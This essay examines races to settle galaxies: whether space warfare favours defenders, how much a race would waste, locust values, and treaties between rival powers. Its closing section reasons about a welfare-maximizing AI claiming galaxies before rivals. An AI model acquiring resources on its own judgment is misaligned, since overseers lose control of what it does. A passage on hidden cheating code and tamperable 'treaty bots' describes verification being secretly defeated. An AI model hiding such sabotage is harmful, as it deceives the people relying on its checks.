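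The post describes hypothetical probes that multiply on the way by collecting matter from space. A commenter replies that the probes would have to accelerate everything they collected to their own speed, which would slow them down. But a group with enough energy could get much the same result by launching thousands of probes at different parts of the galaxy. If rivals launch soon after each other, the number of probes sent to each galaxy may matter as much as the launch date.

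### Outrunning a rival for good

A fast enough group could reach galaxies that its rival never can, because the expansion of space will carry them away before the rival arrives. It wouldn't have to defend these galaxies against that rival.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how far a probe can get if it accelerates once and then coasts. At 80 per cent of the speed of light it can reach galaxies that are now up to 7.6 billion light years away, and at 99 per cent the limit is 13.3 billion. A group using the faster probes would have about 3.4 billion galaxies to itself, or 82 per cent of those it could reach. If both groups stopped regularly to accelerate again, the share that only the faster group could reach would fall to 47 per cent.

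This advantage lasts only if the slower group stays slow. If it matched its rival's speed a century later, only about 300 galaxies would move out of its reach. It would reach the others a century after its rival, but it could then contest them.

Sandberg notes that a slower group could also escape if it had a long enough head start. A group that maintained 90 per cent of the speed of light would need to leave about 1.65 billion years (in conformal time) before a rival travelling at almost the speed of light. Rivals from the same planet won't have leads like that, so one of them could escape with a large share of the galaxies only by staying faster than the other for a very long time.

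## Can a claim be held against later arrivals?

Arriving first settles who owns a galaxy only if the claim lasts. That depends on whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it.

In a talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) said that people often tell him they are confident that a claim can be held against later arrivals, and that their confidence surprises him. Nobody has fought a war over interstellar distances, so the evidence consists of arguments from known physics, nearly all of which assume that nothing can travel faster than light.

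### Why distance helps the defender

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) analyzes a hypothetical war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. The sides are roughly equal, and each controls the energy of its whole galaxy. He considers attacks by beams of light, fast projectiles and invading probes.

A beam arrives without warning but is hard to aim at anything that can change course. The attacker sees its targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to reach them. Stars and planets follow predictable paths, so they are easy to hit, but a habitat that changes its speed by one kilometre per second in a random direction could be anywhere within about 17 light years of its expected position by the time the beam arrives.

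Projectiles can search for targets as they approach, but they travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. The defender doesn't have to destroy them, because a small push will make them miss. Millidge thinks deflecting them would take far less energy than launching them.

How much warning the defender gets depends on the projectile's speed and on how far away it is when the defender first sees it:

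| Distance when first seen | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99.5% | Warning at 99.995% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (at launch) | 280,000 years | 12,600 years | 125 years |
| 100,000 light years | 11,000 years | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1 light year | 41 days | 44 hours | 26 minutes |

The fastest projectile needs nearly 80 times as much energy per kilogram as the slowest, and dust is more likely to destroy it on the way. Even so, the table shows that the defender's advantage depends on spotting cold, dark objects far from home. Millidge expects defenders to do this with a wide network of outposts, but doesn't think success is guaranteed.

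Invading probes have to brake, which may make them visible for thousands of years. When they land, they face a defender whose industry has had millions of years to grow, and their own supplies are a galaxy away. But replicators can be very light, so an attacker could send huge numbers of them in the hope that a few survive and multiply unnoticed. In Millidge's account, this works only after bombardment has damaged the defender's sensors. To prevent it, the defender would have to watch its whole galaxy for small hostile factories for as long as the threat lasted.

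Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented this argument in a 2026 video, *We can guess what intergalactic war would look like*. He agrees that attackers would usually lose more than they gained, and adds that an attacker with a specific demand could probably get it with smaller losses by negotiating. He relies on Millidge for the physics, so the video isn't independent evidence.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a review of that physics, reports an error of ten orders of magnitude in the optics but says the main conclusion may survive. Millidge's figures are inconsistent. He says that a telescope array would need to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun to see a one-kilometre detail in Andromeda. By the same law, focusing a beam on a spot 300 kilometres wide would take a source about 50 million kilometres across. He suggests thousands of kilometres, which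 is too small by about four orders of magnitude. Correcting this error makes attacking harder, so it doesn't hurt his case, though a Dyson swarm could be wide enough to focus the beam.

### When conquest doesn't pay

A civilization might keep its galaxy but get less value from it. Millidge's defender makes itself hard to hit by taking the hydrogen out of its stars and burning it in billions of wandering habitats. This wastes some energy, and signals take longer to travel between scattered computers, so large minds would think more slowly.

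Cheap defence doesn't automatically make conquest unprofitable. Suppose the holder spends a fraction $d$ of its galaxy's resources on defence, the attacker has to spend $a$ times as much to overcome it, and the war destroys a fraction $b$ of the galaxy's resources. Conquest costs more than it brings in if

$$a\,d > 1 - b$$

If the holder spends 1 per cent of a galaxy's resources on defence and the attacker has to spend 20 times as much, the attack uses resources equal to a fifth of the galaxy's. The attacker still gains unless the war destroys more than four fifths of the galaxy. The holder could deter the attack by spending more than 5 per cent on defence.

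Sandberg treats claims as secure partly because a defender can increase $b$ on purpose. As a scorched-earth deterrent, a civilization that can turn matter into energy could dissipate its resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a net loss. The philosopher and astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a similar argument in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, but only for resources outside stars, which make up less than 0.2 per cent of the Solar System's mass. To threaten to destroy the rest, a defender would need to be able to use up entire stars rapidly, and nobody knows how to do that.

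The invader also has to believe the threat. Once the defender has lost, burning the galaxy no longer protects it. A defender that cares about total well-being would want to burn the galaxy only if it expected the invader's use to be worse than nothing. If the invader would support moderately happy lives there, burning the galaxy would prevent them. To make the threat believable, such a defender would have to commit in advance, for example by building machines that carry it out automatically.

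Sandberg acknowledges that the threat may fail against an invader with goals other than resources. Suppose the attacker values the defender's ruin at a fraction $w$ of a galaxy. Attacking is then a bad bargain only if

$$a\,d > (1 - b) + w$$

Burning everything reduces $1-b$ to zero but leaves $w$ unchanged. In the example above, an attacker that values the defender's ruin at a quarter of a galaxy would attack even if it expected to capture nothing. It could be motivated by ideology or by fear of what the defender might do later. If it mainly wants to stop the defender from using the galaxy, burning the resources achieves that aim. The defender would need stronger defences, and would have to devote more than 1.25 per cent of its resources to them instead of 1 per cent.

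### Where first arrival is least secure

The defender's advantage shrinks at short range. Between stars ten light years apart, the attacker's information is only 20 years old when its beam arrives. The target habitat could be anywhere within about four times the distance from Earth to the Sun, compared with 17 light years in the war with Andromeda. Millidge still gives the defender a slight advantage in a war within one galaxy, but considers the two sides much more evenly matched.

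Early arrivals are also vulnerable until they have had time to build. The first probe to reach a galaxy initially controls one asteroid, and its descendants will need at least 50,000 years to reach every star in a galaxy 100,000 light years across. Millidge expects short wars in galaxies that two sides reach at about the same time.

Alien rivals would rarely reach the same galaxy at nearly the same time. If two civilizations a billion light years apart start together and expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive within 100,000 years of each other in only about 0.03 per cent of each side's territory. Two powers from the same planet could arrive that close together almost everywhere, because a year's difference in launch date or a tiny difference in speed wouldn't separate them by more. Arriving first therefore gives a more secure claim against distant aliens than against rivals from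 the same planet, but a year's delay also matters less against distant aliens.

A civilization would not have to defend its claim against outsiders forever. Sandberg expects cosmic expansion to carry gravitationally bound clusters of galaxies out of each other's reach in about 100 billion years. A civilization that saved its energy for a colder universe 500 billion years from now would have to guard it against rivals from other clusters for only the first fifth of that time, though it would still have to guard against rivals within its own cluster.

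### How likely is defence dominance?

In reply to Carlsmith, one commenter on the talk puts the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80 per cent, based on a short argument rather than a calculation. The commenter argues that places in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can spend a small share of the available resources on defence and force an attacker to spend far more. The commenter mentions two weaknesses in this argument. The most efficient structures may be unable to dodge, which would mean defending them takes a lot of resources in practice, and some weapons might set off destructive chain reactions.

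The 80 per cent estimate covers attempts to take resources, not attempts to destroy them. The commenter separately gives about a 40 per cent chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay. In this hypothetical process, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a disturbance starts a bubble of different physics that spreads at the speed of light. If the two guesses are independent, they imply a 48 per cent chance that defence is dominant and no one could trigger vacuum decay.

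Both guesses are rough, but they affect the case for haste much less than uncertainty about how far away the rivals are. The expected loss from delay is proportional to the chance that claims hold, so lowering that chance from 80 to 48 per cent reduces the loss by 40 per cent. Different assumptions about the rivals' distance can change it by a factor of millions.

### The vulnerable universe

Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that some dangers could destroy the civilizations of an entire galaxy, and that settling more stars makes such a disaster more likely. In a 2026 follow-up he calls this the vulnerable universe hypothesis. His examples include vacuum decay, self-replicating weapons and harmful ideas that spread from one civilization to another. Nearly all of them spread by themselves or have unlimited range, and he doubts there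 is any defence against vacuum decay. His estimate of the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent.

Stone quotes Ord's point that 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of these risks every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance for the galaxy would be about 10 per cent per century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. This assumes the systems act independently. If they all ran the same AI, shared the same values or watched each other closely, the risk could be much lower.

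The main argument that defenders have the advantage also doesn't apply to harmful ideas, because a signal takes few resources to send and doesn't have to slow down on arrival. Millidge leaves persuasion out of his analysis by assuming that each galaxy is unified and corrects its own errors. He also expects cryptography to favour defenders over hackers.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk warns that vacuum decay might let agents with few resources destroy everything unless someone polices every region. This gives a civilization a reason to hurry, so that it reaches places before a careless rival does. But it also has a reason to wait. The commenter points out that a race to launch probes could make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere, and a civilization that hurries may create independent settlements that it later has to police.

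### Would settled space be violent?

Phil Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that space settlers would come into conflict even if they all came from Earth. Settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign themselves and develop their own cultures until they could no longer understand or trust one another. They would then face a security dilemma, in which weapons built for protection look to the other side like preparations for an attack. On Earth, a state can keep the peace between people who don't trust each other. But a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, a nearby star by galactic standards, so no government could respond to a conflict there in time.

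Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either. With billions of civilizations, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and new weapons often appear before there is any defence against them. Even a peaceful civilization might then strike first out of fear. Gwern, in *Colder Wars*, agrees that mutual deterrence will fail in space and thinks pre-emptive strikes are almost certain.

Ćirković replies that natural selection produced our aggression, and that minds which can copy and redesign themselves would abandon it. This doesn't solve the security dilemma, because peaceful civilizations can still fear each other. His argument about logistics is more convincing. He thinks defenders would be orders of magnitude better at gathering information, supplying their forces and concentrating them where needed. The exception would be a large gap in technology, which he considers possible between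 humans and aliens but very unlikely between groups of human origin.

He also argues that plunder would be pointless, because even if settlers had taken 99 per cent of the Galaxy's stars, billions would still be undefended. This holds only while unclaimed stars remain. Competitors that want everything in reach would eventually claim those too, and could then gain territory only by taking it from someone else.

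Ćirković dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy galaxies. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. This addresses only the physical destruction of a galaxy, and the dangers on Stone's list could kill everyone in a galaxy without moving any stars. On vacuum decay, he objects that nobody knows whether space is unstable. That is a good reason not to assume that it is, but it doesn't make the danger negligible.

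Ćirković adds that if such weapons were possible, staying on Earth wouldn't protect us, because alien settlers could use them against us. Torres assumes that no aliens can colonize the universe, and Ćirković thinks it would be strange to bet humanity's future on that.

### Three ways it could turn out

Arriving early matters most if defence is dominant, because each galaxy then belongs to whoever settled it first. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would leave its neighbours alone, because a war would use up more material than it gained. Wiblin describes the settlement period as a land grab that lasts a few million years and decides almost permanently who gets what.

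If attacking takes few resources, borders keep moving, and a civilization's strength matters more than when it arrived. Arriving early then helps only if the civilization turns its extra time and territory into power. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates of territory, the largest civilization could put 300 times as many resources into a conflict as the smallest. The smallest could still be safe in a patchwork with stable borders, but it would probably lose everything in a continuing contest. Saving resources for a colder universe would also be harder, because each side would need to use them for weapons. Carlsmith worries about this case because rivals with locust values, which favour growth and consumption for their own sake, might like building weapons and refuse to limit them.

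The third possibility is that mature civilizations are nearly impossible to defeat but young ones are easy to destroy. Millidge thinks humanity will be extremely vulnerable while it depends on planets, and even while it is building its first Dyson swarm, because both follow predictable orbits. A rival that expects to fear us later would have a reason to strike before we mature, especially if mature defences are strong. That would give us a reason to quickly spread backups around the Solar System, rather than to rush to claim distant galaxies. Wiblin thinks we could almost certainly spread those backups within a thousand years.

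Millidge takes it as some evidence against hostile neighbours that Earth has shown visible signs of life for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has destroyed it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to conclude that hostile neighbours exist.

Distance also limits how soon aliens could respond to our technology. Light from our first factories won't reach Andromeda for nearly 2.5 million years, and a beam sent in response would take another 2.5 million years to reach us. A rival on Earth, however, could see a launch within minutes and attack while the probes were still in the Solar System.

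## How much do rivals waste by racing, and can they agree not to?

Two powers that race for the same galaxies may both end up worse off. Each uses material for faster probes, spare probes and weapons, and if they use equal amounts, neither gains any territory. They could avoid this waste by agreeing in advance how to divide the galaxies. The value of such an agreement depends on how much a race would waste, which could be anywhere from most of the available resources to less than a millionth of them.

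### Why a frontier selects for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) made the best-known argument for expecting waste. He treats stars and other concentrations of material as oases in an almost empty desert. A small craft, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis, builds industry there and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. He assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists differ in how they behave and pass their habits on to their descendants.

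Every generation goes through the same steps. A seed lands and spends $s$ years building up local industry, which then produces new seeds that fly a distance $x$ at speed $v$. The colonists choose these quantities, along with each seed's hardness $h$, meaning how well it survives dust and other hazards. The average number of seeds that survive to the next oasis is

$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C(v,h)\,A(x,v,h)}$$

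$R(s)$ is the amount of resources the colony can use after $s$ years, $C$ is the amount one seed requires, and $A$ is the number of seeds that must leave for one to survive the trip. A generation takes $s + x/v$ years, so the lineage advances at an average speed of $x/(s + x/v)$.

If $G$ is above one for a lineage at the front, some of its members could launch a little earlier, or fly a little further, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until the front belongs to whichever lineage advances fastest while only just replacing itself, with $G$ equal to one. At that point, if an oasis launches a million seeds, on average 999,999 of them fail.

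Colonists at the front would spend resources on making their seeds harder to destroy. If the risk of loss per light year is constant and a colony would otherwise need to send a million seeds, making them twice as hard to destroy reduces the number needed to a thousand. Colonists would therefore spend up to a thousand times as much on each seed. A colony that spent those resources on a pleasant life at home would fall behind, and its descendants would find the next oases already taken.

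Hanson finds that colonists wait to leave each oasis until growth there starts to slow, because a colony that is still growing quickly can launch many more seeds if it waits a little longer. He suggests that if the earliest colonists followed roughly the same strategies as those at the front, they wouldn't leave the Solar System in earnest until its economic growth had begun to slow.

### What the colonists leave behind

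Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who want to keep up with the front ignore any resource that takes too long to use, which could include most of a star's light and nearly all of its mass. He partly used the model to explain how aliens could have passed through our part of the universe and left it looking empty.

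The paper's title therefore suggests more destruction than its model predicts. Hanson never estimates what share of the resources a race would destroy. A slower wave of colonists with different preferences could also follow the first and use the resources it left behind, although he doesn't model this in detail.

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter about life a million years from now, covered those who stay behind in more detail. If every colony used everything it had to catch up with the front, the regions behind it would contain little but wreckage and abandoned settlements. But if even a few colonies have a little industry left after they launch, and some colonists stay and give up the chase, they can rebuild and then send seeds to the deserted oases around them. On a cosmic timescale, the whole region is soon full again.

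Competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving people behind, because doing so puts colonists at only a slight disadvantage. Hanson also assumes that settled oases are easy to defend. If so, a region's long-term owners are descended from the frontier colonists who left people there, and it's hard to predict what those owners will want. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

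### Racing first and using the galaxies later

A civilization that cares about something other than speed could also race as hard as anyone and pursue its real aims afterwards. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and says Paul Christiano developed it in 2013.

An instruction to create good lives later, or to obey orders that arrive later, would add very little weight to a self-replicating probe, which already has to carry an AI, maps of the sky and plans for a whole industry. The instruction might add a billionth to that data and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind one without the instruction. These figures are guesses, but even if the slowdown were a thousand times larger, the probe would be only 10 light years behind.

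Because the reachable universe is finite, a slightly slower lineage can avoid being surrounded by a faster one. In an endless universe, the faster lineage would eventually get ahead and surround it, however small the difference in speed. If two rivals start 10 light years apart and one is slower by a trillionth, the faster one must travel 10 trillion light years to gain another 10 light years on it. That is about 600 times the distance to the edge of the reachable universe.

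Selection also needs many generations, and the number depends on how far a probe can travel before it has to stop and build others:

| Distance per trip | Generations to reach the edge |
|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1.65 billion |
| 1 million light years | 16,500 |
| 330 million light years (about the width of a large cosmic void) | 50 |
| Directly to each galaxy | 1 |

Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light years in one trip, so his colonists go through at least 16,500 generations. Sandberg points out that the long-range settlement he and Armstrong proposed takes only a few generations, which leaves much less room for selection. If they are right about what probes can do, a civilization could also reach every star in its own galaxy in one or two steps.

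Copying errors could produce new lineages that value speed above everything else, but digital probes can compare copies and correct errors far better than living things can. Selection would then act only on differences between the original colonists, which might still be enough to favor such lineages. Hanson argues that even one or two colonists determined to win whatever the sacrifice could dominate the front after enough generations.

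The same numbers affect how much survives if everyone does burn what they hold to reach the next target. Nobody has a reason to burn the last galaxies they reach, because there is nowhere further to go. If each trip covers half the total distance to the edge, seven eighths of the territory lies in the last step and survives, compared with about 6 per cent if each trip covers only 2 per cent of the distance. Racing first and enjoying the galaxies later therefore leaves much more to enjoy if probes can make very long trips.

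### How much fuel could a race use?

Speed alone probably doesn't use many resources, because a fairly small region holds enough energy for any speed that a probe could survive. One solar system can supply the energy for a Lorentz factor of 2. Sandberg calculates that even a Lorentz factor of 100 million needs a region only 464 times as wide. That region holds at most 100 million solar systems' worth of material, or about a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars.

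Expansion at more realistic speeds uses far fewer resources. By Sandberg's formula, a civilization that could turn matter into energy perfectly would need one solar system's mass to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of the speed of light. (He gives a tenth of this figure, apparently by mistake.) He concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, except when a civilization sends huge numbers of probes through dangerous dust, or sends huge numbers because each one adds a chance of winning a race that neither side can win by going faster.

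Colonists can also burn a star only as fast as they can extract its energy. The Sun gives off about 7 parts in 100 million of its mass as energy every million years. Colonists who captured all its light for a million years and used up every planet and asteroid would still leave more than 99.8 per cent of the Solar System's mass. To burn most of a solar system in a race, they would need a much faster way of turning matter into energy. One speculative method is to feed matter into small black holes and collect the radiation they emit.

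No one knows whether this is possible on the scale of a star, and the few estimates of the total waste are personal judgements. One is a chance of about 30 per cent that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the Galaxy's resources, revised down from an earlier view that this was probable. That seems reasonable, if perhaps a little high, given how many technologies the competitors would need before they could burn that much.

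A race could also waste resources by making people use them too soon. The aestivation argument, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season, favors saving energy for computation until the universe is colder. Sandberg warns that early conflicts could therefore cause enormous losses, even if probes used little of the fuel.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel dispute this in a published comment. They argue that a computer can already transfer the entropy from erasing errors to matter that is far from equilibrium. A given amount of such matter can absorb the same number of errors today as in the distant future, so waiting gains nothing. If they are right, a race wastes only the resources it burns or destroys. But if they are wrong, a race that leads both sides to use their energy now could waste most of what the galaxies might have supported, even if the race itself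 uses hardly any fuel.

### A contest for one galaxy

A simple contest shows how rivals can waste a great deal even when each acts sensibly. Two powers, A and B, each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn part of what it owns to improve its chances, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total effort. If A burns $c_A$ and B burns $c_B$, A ends up with

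$$U_A = 0.5 - c_A + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

A gains from burning slightly more as long as $c_B/(c_A+c_B)^2$ is greater than one. When both sides burn the same amount, this stops being true at 0.25, so each burns 0.25, which is half of what it owns. Each then gets half of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.75. If they had split the second galaxy equally without burning anything, each would have finished with 1.

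The result depends on the assumption that a side which makes twice the effort gets twice the share. We can relax this by making A's share

$$\frac{c_A^{\,r}}{c_A^{\,r} + c_B^{\,r}}$$

where $r$ measures the returns to effort. Raising effort by 1 per cent improves a side's odds by about $r$ per cent. If the prize is worth $V$ and both sides can afford it, each spends

$$c = \frac{rV}{4}$$

and together they burn $rV/2$.

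| Returns to effort, $r$ | Share won by a side that spends twice as much | Burned by each side (share of the prize) | Burned in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 100% |

Above $r = 2$ this solution no longer works, because each side would do better by giving up. As $r$ grows without bound, the contest approaches one in which whoever spends slightly more wins everything. Two equal rivals then have to choose their spending unpredictably, and on average they together spend as much as the prize is worth.

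If the powers contest a series of galaxies, each only once, and winning one gives no advantage in the next contest, they still waste $r/2$ of everything they contest, however many galaxies there are. If the early galaxies are also useful as bases, they are worth more than their own resources, and the powers will spend more on them.

The disagreement about waste is therefore largely about $r$. The usual reason to expect a low $r$ is that extra speed brings steeply diminishing returns. Going faster than a Lorentz factor of 1,000 saves at most 500 years over a billion light years. Spreading through a large galaxy takes at least 50,000 years, so arriving 500 years earlier would hardly change how much of it each side got.

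But diminishing returns to speed don't guarantee a low $r$, because the rivals can spend their energy on more probes instead of faster ones. In Sandberg's lottery between equally fast probes, a side's chance of winning is its share of the probes, which makes $r$ exactly one. If the winner keeps the whole prize, the rivals have a reason to spend half its value, together, on probes. They could also spend more on escorts and weapons, and nobody knows what returns those would bring.

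The contest model also leaves out how quickly a colony can get energy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a newly settled system would need about 40 years before it could launch probes. In that time, a star like the Sun radiates about 3 parts in a trillion of its mass. A colony that relied on starlight couldn't use a quarter of its star's mass to reach the next star without waiting so long that its rivals got there first. Rivals would therefore waste a very large share of their resources only if effort had high returns and they could convert matter into energy quickly.

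### Rivals who want to burn things

Both sides in the contest would prefer to burn less, but neither wants to be the only one to cut back, so an agreement that binds them both leaves them both better off. But a power with locust values doesn't regard burning its resources as a loss, and has no reason to agree to stop.

Suppose $r = 1$ and B is a locust that cares only about getting the next galaxy, so it burns everything it owns. A's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the second galaxy. A ends up with 0.59 of a galaxy, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary rival. The locust takes the other 71 per cent of the second galaxy and can burn that in the next round.

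The strategy-stealing assumption, which claims that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy their rivals use, fails here. A can compete with an AI that wants to make paperclips by doing everything the AI does until the last step, then creating good lives instead of paperclips. But A can match the locust only by burning what A wanted to keep.

The locust's advantage also depends on $r$. It wins 57 per cent of the second galaxy if $r$ is 0.1 and 51 per cent if $r$ is 0.01. People who think extra effort gains very little can therefore be fairly relaxed about both the waste and the locusts. If extra effort gains a lot, good values are at a disadvantage that no treaty with the locust can remove. The locust might still accept a border if war would leave it less to consume, but it would burn everything on its own side.

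This problem could arise even if there are no locusts at the start. Assadi describes how, in an uncoordinated expansion, those who use resources only to reproduce and claim more space might gradually replace everyone who wants resources for anything else. The main defence is to prevent such values from arising, or those who hold them from gaining much power, before they spread beyond anyone's reach. Someone would have to decide which values are dangerous and enforce that decision, and they may abuse that much control.

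Good values can also be a handicap against rivals that aren't locusts. A power with good values may refuse to lie or to use a strategy that causes great suffering. It may have to protect fragile human bodies, or spend effort making sure its descendants keep its values. A rival that doesn't care about any of this avoids these limits and the extra work.

### Agreeing to divide the galaxies

If both sides dislike waste, they have a range of deals to choose from. In the original contest, each gets 0.75 by racing, so each should accept any peaceful division that gives it at least a quarter of the second galaxy. Every split between 25:75 and 75:25 is therefore better for both than a race. If $r$ is 0.1, the range narrows to between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent for each side. When a race would waste little, the sides have less to gain from a deal and less room to disagree about its terms.

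Rivals from the same planet could divide the sky by direction, or share out galaxies one by one. They could draw lots for anything they couldn't split, with the odds weighted by each side's strength. The hard part is getting the sides to trust each other.

Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons why even rational powers fail to make deals that would benefit both. They may have different information about who would win, and each may have a reason to hide what it knows. For example, a country might want to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but the proof might show its enemy where to strike. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could one day help because they let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it.

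The other difficulty is that rivals may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they give it 60 per cent of the disputed resources. The extra resources make it stronger, so it may later demand more. This would be a serious problem within the Solar System, where one side could use a larger share of the asteroids to build a larger industry, then use that industry to force new terms.

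Signatories could put something valuable in escrow and lose it if they cheat. Assadi takes this idea from proposals for climate treaties and suggests it could also secure peace treaties. Escrow would work best while both sides were still close to home. A deposit in the Solar System gives little leverage over a probe halfway to another galaxy, and nobody can catch the probe if it has a large enough lead.

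Hanson describes a limited time for making rules. While the home region is still growing and inventing, later, better-equipped missions can overtake anyone who breaks away. Once that growth slows and enough different colonists are leaving quickly, threats and rewards from home no longer reach those at the front. Sandberg stresses that bad rules, or none, could cause major waste if the settlers lose contact before anyone corrects the problem.

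A lasting agreement would therefore need enforcement that travels with the probes. Each side could inspect the other's probes before launch, and the two could jointly build robots to go with every mission and enforce the border. Assadi calls these robots "treaty bots", an idea from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and warns that each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the shared design.

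That may be difficult. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write harmful programs that look innocent, asked for a program that appeared to check whether an object was really a nuclear warhead but helped a country cheat at disarmament. The winning entry secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping the real ones. A similar trick in a probe's software might stay hidden until the probe was millions of light years away.

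Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts it would be so easy, because an AI built like today's neural networks may understand its own workings little better than we understand our brains. Better technology could also make deception easier. Still, two powers that both want an agreement might choose simpler, more transparent machines for their probes, even if slightly less capable.

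Competition might encourage some cooperation. Hanson suggests that groups of colonists could follow a shared path through space, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. A group that wasted fewer seeds this way would gradually take over more of the front. Such cooperation would reduce waste within each group, but the groups would still race each other.

Distant alien civilizations cannot agree in advance not to race. If two of them start expanding at the same time and at nearly the speed of light, their fronts meet before light from either's home has reached the other's home. By then, they can only negotiate about territory they already hold.

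### Why the more reckless side gets a better deal

An agreement can remove the waste and still give the more careful side a bad deal. In the earlier contest with $r$ equal to one, suppose each power gets what it would have had without an agreement plus half of the total gain from making one. If failing to agree leads only to a race, the gain is half a galaxy, and each power ends up with one galaxy.

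Now suppose that if talks fail, there is an even chance of a war that destroys everything. Otherwise, the powers race as before. B treats total destruction as worth zero. A cares about everyone who would die, and considers it as bad as losing a further galaxy. Failure is now worth 0.375 to B and −0.125 to A:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.375 \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = -0.125$$

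Agreeing gains the two sides 1.75 galaxies in total, so B gets 1.25 and A gets 0.75. They avoid fighting and burn no resources, but A does no better than it would have in a race without the danger of war.

A can't just copy B's position, because A minds the outcome that B is willing to risk. A could commit in advance to rejecting anything less than half, but if B similarly committed to demanding more than half, A would have created the danger it wanted to avoid. The strategy-stealing assumption can therefore fail even when neither side is a locust and both are good at negotiating.

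This matters most between rivals on the same planet, where a war could plausibly destroy both before either has left. The careful side would benefit from making war less destructive, for example by building shelters and distant backups, because the other side's willingness to risk ruin would then give it less bargaining power.

### Escaping competition altogether

Assadi asks more generally whether humanity will choose its future, or whether competition will produce one that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were often sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers gradually displaced them. No one could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

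Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent this kind of future. A world government could ban practices that help in competition but that nobody wants. Several powers that coordinated well could do the same by treaty. If defence had a large enough advantage over attack, each group could ignore its competitors without losing its territory.

None of these conditions guarantees a good choice, but Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could escape competition without at least one. If that is right, the chance of a future shaped by competition is at least

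$$P(\text{no world government}) \times P(\text{no strong coordination}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage})$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who gave even odds to each of the first two and accepted the rough 80 per cent guess for defence dominance would get a minimum of 5 per cent. (The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first.)

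This minimum may be too high for space, because competition also needs time to change anyone's values. If probes can travel directly to distant galaxies with fixed instructions, settlement could be over within one or two generations, and the original values would survive even without any of the three conditions. The argument is much stronger if every journey requires thousands of short trips.

A defensive advantage also doesn't end the race for unclaimed territory, and may even intensify it. Coordination matters more for preventing waste at the frontier, and it has to come early. A world government that lasted a million years might still govern only a tiny part of the future, but if it set the rules for the first probes, those rules could outlast it.

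Assadi is cautious about trying to create one. A global tyranny might be unusually stable, because it would have no outside rivals to overthrow it and no freer country for its citizens to compare it with. Coordination between several powers may be a more promising aim. Each power could still resist the others, but any of them could also refuse to sign an agreement and start launching spacecraft.

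## How much worse would a rival's use of the resources be?

When a rival takes a galaxy, a welfare-maximizing AI loses only the difference between the well-being it would have created there and the well-being the rival creates. The earlier formula for the loss from delay accounts for this with the factor $1 - r$, where $r$ is the galaxy's value under the rival's control as a fraction of its value under the AI's control.

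The table shows three cases, counting the AI's own use of one galaxy as 1.

| Rival's use of the galaxy | $r$ | Change if the AI would otherwise have used it | Change if it would otherwise have stayed empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the AI's | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Worthless | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| As bad as the AI's is good | −1 | −2 | −1 |

In the bottom row, half the loss comes from suffering and half from good lives that never happen, so an AI facing such a rival would gain something just by keeping the galaxy empty.

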